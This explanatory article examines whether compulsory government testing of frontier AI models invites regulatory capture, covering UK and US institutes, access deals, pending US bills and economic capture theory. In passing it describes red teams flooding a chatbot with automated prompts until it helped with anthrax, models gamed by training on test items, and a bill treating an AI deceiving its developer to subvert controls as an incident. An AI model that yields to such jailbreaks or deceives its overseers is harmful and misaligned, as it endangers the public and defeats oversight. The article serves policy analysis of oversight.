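# Regulatory capture risks in compulsory government testing of AI models

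## Government AI testing and the meaning of regulatory capture

In government AI testing, state-run technical units examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for weaknesses in the safeguards around those abilities. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two units in November 2023, and other governments followed. Most of the testing depends on voluntary agreements, under which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) gives officials access to a model and may later end that access. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed replacing these voluntary arrangements with legal duties.

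Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences the public body that oversees it to serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A body with legal powers to test AI models might end up serving the companies it oversees, because they would be few, very rich and far more knowledgeable about their models than any official.

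### What a government tester does with a model

Testing starts with a negotiation over access. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of one. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models, before anyone had settled what that access would include. Officials asked for the model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained network, which allow much deeper inspection than conversation does. The companies refused because weights are their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite the same request from others. Officials then concluded that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned and dropped the request.

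The model stays on the developer's computers, and the testers connect to it remotely. Some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to type nothing classified into the model. The testers therefore have to ask about harmless substitutes for classified subjects. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed experimental advice on a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

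Some tests measure ability by setting the model a long task, in software engineering for example, and seeing how far it gets. In spring 2026 the British testers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could speed through a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Other tests measure safeguards, with a "red team" acting as the attacker. In one session that the newspaper describes, a chatbot refused to help with making anthrax, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

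Afterwards the testers send their findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the problem and report back. Some results also go to national security agencies, and the institute publishes part of its research. But as of January 2025, it often declined to disclose either its evaluation results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. When neither is public, it is hard for outsiders to tell a lenient tester from a strict one.

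A government tester can identify dangers but cannot certify that a model is safe because, according to Irving, the science is too weak to rule out every risk, and some of the necessary experiments can for now happen only inside the companies. Neither the British nor the American body can order a developer to fix a fault or delay a release. It is less clear how much the testers learn about how models are made. The Star reports that British researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the AI Security Institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to developers' "development approaches". These accounts could both be true if the companies discuss their safety methods but not how they train their models, but the website does not specify what the access includes.

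### The three main bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a research organisation with no regulatory power. It grew out of a 2023 task force, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, which must cover several years because its own site lists a yearly budget of £66 million.

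The American body, part of the Commerce Department, has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes CAISI as the creation of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists it among centres that no statute authorises. Another secretary could therefore presumably reshape or close it.

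Published figures for CAISI's budget disagree. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives $15 million, a number taken from another think tank, the Institute for Progress, which calls it an "operational budget". The most likely explanation, though unconfirmed, is that the operating budget includes money from the centre's parent agency or elsewhere on top of its allocation. The difference hardly matters for most purposes. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year to do what the White House's AI Action Plan had assigned to it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*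 prices an enlarged version at $67 million to $155 million. Even $15 million is less than a quarter of the lowest of these estimates.

The centre also has problems besides funding. ABC News reported that by November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and was reporting informally to a White House office.

The third body, the European Union's AI Office, has regulatory powers that the British, American and Japanese institutes lack. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups those institutes together as technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The AI Office, which opened in early 2024 with €46.5 million in setup funding, has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models as the institutes do, but it also regulates the whole AI market in the EU. Of the three bodies, it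 comes closest to a testing body with legal authority. Araujo and colleagues also recorded an early concern about capture among critics of the first institutes, who thought the institutes' closeness to industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality.

### Access deals from 2023 to 2026

The first deal dates from May 2023, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to give the government access to models before release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

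In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with three more large American developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In early June President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. This review was also voluntary, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration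 has not said how it will monitor their compliance.

Sexton points out that a developer can leave a voluntary framework at any time. This possibility influenced British officials in 2023. They believed it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing the access that the institute's work depended on.

### What the three American bills would compel

Compulsory testing means a legal duty to submit a model for government testing, whether or not the government can block its release. Three proposals in Congress come close to this or go further, but none was law in early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that the bills all include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a regime of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ on who examines the models.

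| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
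| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require developers to keep a safety framework that states the danger levels at which they will act and what they will do. They would also have to publish reports on new models and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) defines these incidents to include theft of model weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. An auditor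 that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that this power would cover even models used only inside the company.

Sexton pointed out that the July text, despite its auditing provisions, never required anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version. The July text would have barred states from passing certain AI laws. The revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place, but it is still the least prescriptive of the three.

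Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on December 3, 2026. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime because every advanced model would need approval before release, although private organisations would do the verifying.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19, and Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Under the discussion draft that followed, government staff would test models before a company deployed them, even internally. CAISSI could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect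 for 18 months.

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would impose compulsory testing in the strict sense, with public employees running the tests. Under the other two, the government would license the testers and act on their reports, so a company wanting a lenient result could try to influence the private verifier rather than the agency. Sexton acknowledges this danger, because the companies would pay the verifiers that audit them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar federal framework, suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

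### What counts as capture

In a 2006 literature review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished two senses of regulatory capture. In the broad sense, it is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from taxes to research policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. A developer lobbying Congress over the three bills would fit only the broad sense. A developer trying to influence the judgement of CAISSI's testers would be close to the narrow sense, though frontier AI has several competing companies rather than a monopoly.

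Like the narrow sense of regulatory capture, the definition at the start of this section concerns an overseer and the industry it oversees. It applies even without a monopoly, and it requires a departure from the public interest. Without that requirement, almost any contact between the two would count as capture. For example, a developer who shows a testing body that one of its tests is broken has influenced that body, but the public benefits.

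Developers can influence evaluators in several ways. The crudest is material capture, which works through rewards and threats. For example, an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer might tone down a damaging finding about its model. Cultural capture works through shared outlook, status and social ties, without any reward or threat. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea to explain why financial regulators were lenient before the 2008 crisis. Suppose a tester came from the same laboratories as a developer's staff, admires them and goes to the same parties. The tester will be inclined to believe them when they say a risk is under control, and would be sincerely offended by any suggestion of bias.

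Information capture arises because the overseer depends on the industry for facts, methods and tools. If a testing body measures a model's biology skills with a test the developer wrote, it may overlook whatever the developer overlooked or preferred to leave out. The result can favor the developer even when everyone involved is honest.

Any of these routes can lead to what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which influence weakens or prevents regulation. This happens, for example, when developers persuade legislators to remove the blocking power from a testing bill. Influence can also add rules, if established companies want requirements that newcomers cannot meet. The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies, so a warning about "capture" is of little use to someone drafting a bill unless it specifies which kind is meant.

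Real cases are rarely this clear. The British retreat over model weights resembles capture, since a public body dropped a demand because the companies disliked it and it needed their cooperation. But officials also decided that they could run their tests without the weights, and some privately conceded that asking for them had been a mistake. The public lost little at the time if they were right, and more if the tests did need the weights and officials had persuaded themselves otherwise. The known facts do not settle which of these happened.

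Other failings can look like capture. A testing body may pass a dangerous model because its methods are poor, and Irving's remarks on the state of the science suggest that even the best-funded institute runs this risk. Better research would help correct such incompetence or ignorance, but stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not.

Underfunding is harder to distinguish from capture. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a legal testing requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI can carry out the tests, so an agency without the staff to examine every frontier release will let some through unexamined, much as a captured one would. Underfunding could itself result from corrosive capture if developers had lobbied to keep the budget small. However, ABC News reports that at least one developer, OpenAI, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, though a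 company might have selfish reasons, too, for wanting a stronger tester.

Political control means steering by elected officials or their appointees for their own ends. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to it worldwide. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than its competitors. According to Sexton, another company had discovered a way to bypass the model's safeguards and alerted administration officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Department of War, and notes that the administration responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has similar capabilities. If it was, the episode was political control that hurt a developer. But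 the episode began with a call from a company, and if that company had a commercial motive, industry influence also played a part. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

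## The view that compulsory testing would come to serve the largest developers

On one view, a legal duty to test AI models would eventually benefit the companies it was meant to restrain, even if nobody involved behaved badly. A few developers would have billions of dollars at stake in the decisions of one small office. The public would rarely follow those decisions, and officials would mostly hear from the companies. The argument comes from economists and political scientists who studied railways, airlines and trucking. Most writers who now apply it to AI are discussing regulation in general, and their argument covers testing bodies only by extension.

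### Stigler's market for regulation

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as a good with a supply and a demand, where the demand comes from industries. Only the state can lawfully compel people, and an industry can profit from that power by obtaining subsidies, keeping out new competitors, weakening substitutes for its product, or having officials fix its prices. Stigler thought established firms usually prefer entry barriers over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He pointed to American agencies that controlled entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed motor carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight hauled by trucking companies grew immensely.

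Politicians supply the regulation, and they need votes and money. Voters choose representatives only every few years and on many issues at once, so they rarely have good reason to study a policy that costs each of them a little money. In Stigler's example, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was roughly $25 a person, too little for most people to investigate, but the refiners who held the quotas had a strong incentive to defend them. Stigler believed that an informed public would have rejected the quotas in a direct vote. But a legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face a well-funded effort by each of them to elect someone more obliging.

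Companies also struggle to organise, since each would like the others to pay for the lobbying. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a compact group of producers overcomes this problem more easily than a mass of consumers. However, Stigler called it only a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation.

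Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on his article that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. He thought criticising regulators was useless. Economists had often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways, and he compared this to denouncing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that the commission would change only if its political support changed and its members' rewards no longer depended on their services to the carriers. If he was right, appointing principled people to run an AI testing body would not protect it from capture for long.

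### Bernstein's life cycle and Wilson's client politics

Political scientists had described the pattern in the 1950s, and Stigler, as Alan Altshuler notes, added an economic explanation. The best known of the earlier accounts, Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), divides an agency's life into four stages. In gestation, public distress over some abuse builds until legislators act. In youth, the agency is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces well-organised companies just as the public loses interest. In maturity, it settles into routine and comes to see its job as managing the industry rather than policing it. In old age, it protects the status quo until a scandal forces reform.

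In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics according to whether a policy's benefits and costs each fall on a few people or on many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

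Stigler's examples are of client politics. The airlines gained a great deal from the Civil Aeronautics Board, while each passenger lost a little. Compulsory AI testing would instead begin with the costs falling on about five developers and the benefits, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, going to everyone. Wilson called this pattern entrepreneurial politics because such laws usually need a skilled advocate who can rouse the public, often after a scandal.

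A pessimist can accept that classification and use Bernstein's account to explain what happens next. After a testing law passes, its advocates and most legislators move on to other issues, while the developers still care about every test. An agency created by entrepreneurial politics may therefore drift towards client politics. The British and American testing bodies are only three years old, so on Bernstein's account any independence they show today is weak evidence of how they would behave in fifteen years. But his scheme is hard to refute because it has no timetable, so its defenders can always say that a vigorous agency has not aged yet.

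### The argument applied to AI

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, meaning that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. His three reasons are rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. In a testing body, these would reinforce one another. A test written for this year's models may be useless next year, so officials would have to keep asking developers what to measure. Testers know mainly what they can observe and lack the developers' knowledge of how the models were trained. Developers can also hire far more lawyers, lobbyists and researchers than CAISSI's small budget allows. Metcalf urges caution and criticises several proposed remedies, but he does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

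*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) similarly treats capture as a predictable outcome that can arise without corruption, through control of the agenda and gaps in expertise. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this could happen. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it, and the companies recommend their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or a different technical design will struggle to comply.

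Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. They relied in part on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened the requirements. Large companies could also absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. When a new state agency began writing detailed rules, the big technology firms commented on its drafts, funded white papers and hired former officials.

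The case supports the pessimists only in part. Dickinson acknowledges that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, and that the outcome could have come about without anyone acting in bad faith. The law also began as entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's sense, because one rich campaigner forced legislators to act against the wishes of some of the world's largest companies. Those companies weakened the law but did not prevent it. Dickinson's conclusion that the choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be" is stronger than this evidence allows.

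*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by the AI Accountability Lab, found 249 instances that fit known patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. However, the study used articles published around events where lobbying was likely, and an attempt to influence a rule may fail. None of the four events concerned a regulator's decision about a particular model.

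### Ball's case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, starts from public choice economics, which studies officials as people with careers and budgets to protect. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that regulated firms often shape rules in subtle ways, which can include ordinary contact with regulators. He thinks regulators in a complex technical field find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise. He also objects that a government regulator has a monopoly, so nobody can turn to a better one. He would prefer competing private certifiers.

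But he doubts that AI developers would be the regulator's most troublesome lobbyists. He writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for regulation that shields them from competition. He worries more about the professions that AI threatens, including teachers, doctors and lawyers, who could press a single regulator to slow the technology down.

Ball described how this might happen in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote it while California was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the governor vetoed in September 2024. In his scenario, the new state office finds few catastrophic risks to police, and its staff want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents begin to replace public schools with AI tutors, and teachers' unions ask legislators to intervene. The office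 already regulates the models behind the tutors, so it examines the developers' safety paperwork more harshly, perhaps demands internal records, and is rewarded with more staff and wider powers.

This hypothetical story describes a regulator that becomes too strict with developers. It is not regulatory capture as defined here, because the influence comes from outside the regulated industry. Ball therefore only partly supports the view that compulsory testing would serve the largest developers. He also does not oppose testing in itself, since his list of useful safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security tests before release.

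### Industries regulated against their will

If industries acquire regulation, it is hard to explain why so many fight it. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 over the objections of car manufacturers, a year before Stigler's article appeared. Stigler knew that some regulation hurts the regulated industry and gave heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards as examples. He called these cases exceptional and said the same theory could explain them.

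Stigler's own study of trucking looked at the weight limits that every American state placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not easily take over, and where the roads were better. Regulation often hurt the truckers and benefited whichever groups had political strength. This evidence supports the claim that regulation tends to favour well-organised groups, which is broader than his famous sentence. In AI, those groups might be the developers or the professions that Ball worries about.

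Stigler's statistics on occupational licensing were weaker. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, but he acknowledged that more than half of his estimated effects were not statistically significant. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Richard Posner judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Congress also undercut Stigler's best examples when it opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, against the wishes of many of the protected companies.

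Profiting from compulsory testing also does not prove that a developer has captured the tester. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study two firms, one that develops a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this analysis, badly designed minimum safety standards could make AI less safe, because the first firm relied on requirements placed on the second. Other rules improved safety and left both firms better off.

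### Peltzman's amendment and a tester with five companies

Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), turned Stigler's account into a formal model and showed that the costs of using politics limit how much the winning group can gain. In the simplest case, a regulator sets a price, *p*, so as to maximise political support, *M*. Support rises with the industry's profit, *π*, and falls as the price rises, because consumers object. The regulator does best where

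−(∂*M*/∂*p*) / (∂*M*/∂*π*) = d*π*/d*p*

The regulator sets the price at the point where the support lost among consumers from a slightly higher price equals the support gained from the industry's extra profit. This price is higher than consumers want but lower than the one that would maximise the industry's profit, because at the profit-maximising price a small cut costs the firms almost nothing and still pleases consumers.

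The same reasoning applies to an AI testing body if we replace price with leniency. At the degree of leniency developers prefer, slightly tougher testing would hurt them very little and would win some public approval. A body that wanted support from both would therefore be at least somewhat stricter than developers wished. How much stricter would depend on whether the public could see the difference, because voters cannot reward strictness they never hear about. A compulsory tester that disclosed as little as the British institute often has would move closer to what developers prefer. If the public noticed nothing, the body would be as lenient as developers wished, and Stigler's original prediction would hold.

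Safety rules that protect the public can still favour large companies. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman cites American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, both of which imposed high fixed costs that large firms could bear more easily than small ones. Legislators could avoid much of this in AI by exempting small firms, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that a frontier AI statute cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. But the tester would then deal almost entirely with the few companies best able to influence it.

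There are only about five such companies, so they could organise easily, and none could easily leave the lobbying to the others. They also compete fiercely. A lenient result for one developer's model could draw customers away from another developer, so each has a reason to watch how the tester treats the rest. The warning that led to the Fable 5 restrictions came from another company. This rivalry would make it difficult for one developer to win special treatment, at least if the others could find out about it.

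It would give much less protection on questions where the developers' interests coincide. All five would probably prefer short reviews, narrow tests and little disclosure of how they train their models, so the tester would hear much the same request from each of them. The professions Ball has in mind might push the other way, but a teachers' union that wants limits on AI tutors has no particular reason to care how long officials spend testing a model for biological weapons skills.

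## The view that voluntary access is the greater capture risk

People who think voluntary access carries the greater risk of capture are mainly concerned that a developer can refuse to be tested. Officials see nothing without its consent, so the tester depends on the company before any law exists and has to keep it content. The developer can therefore insist on leniency from the first day, whereas pessimists about compulsion expect a compulsory tester to grow lenient over the years.

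Rishi Sunak gave this view its best-known phrase, though he did not hold the view himself. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* quotes him saying that countries should not rely on private firms "marking their own homework", but also that his government would not "rush to regulate". He repeated the homework phrase at the close of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, he announced there that governments and companies would work together to test models before release. The agreement added outside testing, but each company still decided whether to submit a model and which version to submit.

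### How the power to refuse works

Government testing gives a developer free expert help in finding flaws, some official goodwill, a reassuring fact to tell customers, and perhaps a delay in legislation. It can also postpone a launch, produce an embarrassing finding, or expose trade secrets. The developer will cooperate as long as the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, which limits how strict a voluntary tester can be. Officials can work out roughly where that limit lies, so the developer does not need to threaten anyone.

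*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions models of a similar problem, in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation from the industry. A tester that relies on voluntary access has more to fear, because without access it has nothing to test, as British officials recognised in 2023. Access has since been unreliable. By May 2024, three of the four leading developers had reportedly failed to provide the pre-release access that the British institute requested. In September 2026, the institute lost access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold back new models.

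Even so, a voluntary tester may be able to be fairly strict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and a developer would usually rather learn of a flaw from a tester than from a hacker. The tester's dependence on the company's goodwill should therefore matter little when engineers can fix the problem in a week, and most when the right advice would be expensive to follow, for example to postpone a launch for months while competitors go ahead.

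### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for approval powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, along with experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. The institute's *Safety first?* (2024) concludes that tests help to explore what a model can do but cannot establish that products built on it are safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which it does well. Small changes after testing can also override a model's safeguards, which creates a risk of "bait-and-switch", where the test results are a poor guide to the version the public uses.

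Voluntary access makes these weaknesses harder to correct, because the developer controls what the testers see and usually withholds the training data. Many of the evaluators interviewed also thought that current testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. Commercial pressure leads companies to focus on performance and on failures that would damage their reputations, which may not be the failures that would harm society most.

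The institute compared this with drug regulation. Pharmaceutical companies help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, and the institute accepted that this keeps the standards workable. But the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The institute wanted British testers to have similar authority, with legal powers to see models, training data and documentation and to block dangerous releases. Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. Safety regulators of this kind typically cost more than £100 million a year, and the institute suggested that industry fees or levies might have to help pay for one. It has since called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

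Developers already try to fix flaws that the British testers report to them, so the claim that testing is "only meaningful" with approval powers is too strong. The institute's argument is stronger for cases where testers and developers disagree. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. The committee also observes that most of the firms building the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British mandate would therefore have less force than an American one, and a developer that disliked it could keep a model out of Britain.

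### Third Way's case against government by relationship

Sexton first notes that developers can "walk away at any time", which he says Americans would never tolerate in other sectors with potential safety threats. The United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public.

His more original argument is that the White House already makes decisions about releases without a mandate, through executive orders and export controls. Sexton therefore denies that mandatory vetting would give officials a standing veto over new models. In his view, they already have one but lack a settled procedure for using it. In the Fable 5 case, he cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Under the present system, a company may need only to talk to the right official, whereas swaying a testing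 body with published criteria would require arguing about evidence with that body's technical staff.

Sexton wants every frontier model to undergo an independent evaluation before release, limited to whether the model is safe to release. Officials would publish as much of the evaluation as they could, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. He would give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

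But Sexton concedes that putting release decisions in the executive branch would invite more interference from the White House, and that a future administration could misuse the power for reasons other than safety. The Fable 5 directive was itself legally compulsory, and a testing mandate would add to the government's powers without removing the ones it used there. His evidence supports fixed procedures and publicly stated reasons at least as strongly as it supports compulsory testing.

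### Capture by keeping regulation weak

In Stigler's best-known examples, industries profited from rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss argue that many of the more worrying cases in recent decades involved corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. Moss and Carpenter's concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judges that industries now probably push to reduce regulation considerably more often than to expand it. One way to weaken regulation is pre-emption, in which national authorities override state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised.

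If this is right, the absence of a legal duty to test AI models does not show that the testers are independent, because developers may have helped to prevent the duty. Richard Posner objects that "capture" is the wrong word when firms only want weaker rules and lower costs, but Moss and Carpenter prefer a broader definition that includes such cases. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that most real cases are weak. Supporters of compulsory testing can therefore accept much of what the pessimists predict and still want the law, as long as a somewhat lenient tester would be better than none.

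An industry may prefer a weak regulator to none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. The courts had already limited the powers of the commission that enforced it. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" although its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter records one interested man's prediction and does not show how the commission behaved. The letter also supports the opposing view, because Olney was describing a body created by statute and expected it to grow friendlier to the railways with age.

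Voluntary AI testing could also shield developers from binding rules, as OpenAI's 2025 proposal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy shows. Hundreds of AI bills were pending in the states, and OpenAI warned that they could undercut American technological progress. It suggested relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* reports that companies working with the US AI Safety Institute could receive protection from liability and from state regulation of frontier model security, while their participation remained "purely voluntary and optional". Developers would have been exempt from binding state laws if they cooperated with a tester that could not compel them to do anything. Asking openly for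 a favourable rule, as OpenAI did, is not capture. But the testing body would have had another reason to keep developers happy, because its role would have depended on their participation.

### The cancelled signing of May 2026

A clearer case of successful lobbying came a year later, over an executive order that would not have bound developers. The draft invited them to ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, to give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying there.

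*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. He reportedly said some in the industry worried that voluntary review would become licensing and help China catch up. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign that also included Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. On June 2, President Trump signed a nearly identical order that shortened the 90 days to 30.

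Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary testing had become the most this administration would accept, when it might have been the minimum. The change in the review period also looks like corrosive capture, because the industry reportedly worried that a longer period would delay its products. But the companies were divided, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order (The Washington Times, 2026). There were also reasonable objections to the longer review. Six models had come out in one recent three-month period, and it was unclear whether CAISI could have examined that many. Companies might also have been unable to share models with allied countries doing their own safety tests.

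Trump was also an elected president who, according to one source, "just hates regulation". Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected officials bring it about than when an agency does so without voters' approval. The episode is good evidence that a few wealthy people could influence testing policy in private. Whether it was capture depends on whether the public needed the other 60 days.

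### Whether a tester without powers is less worth capturing

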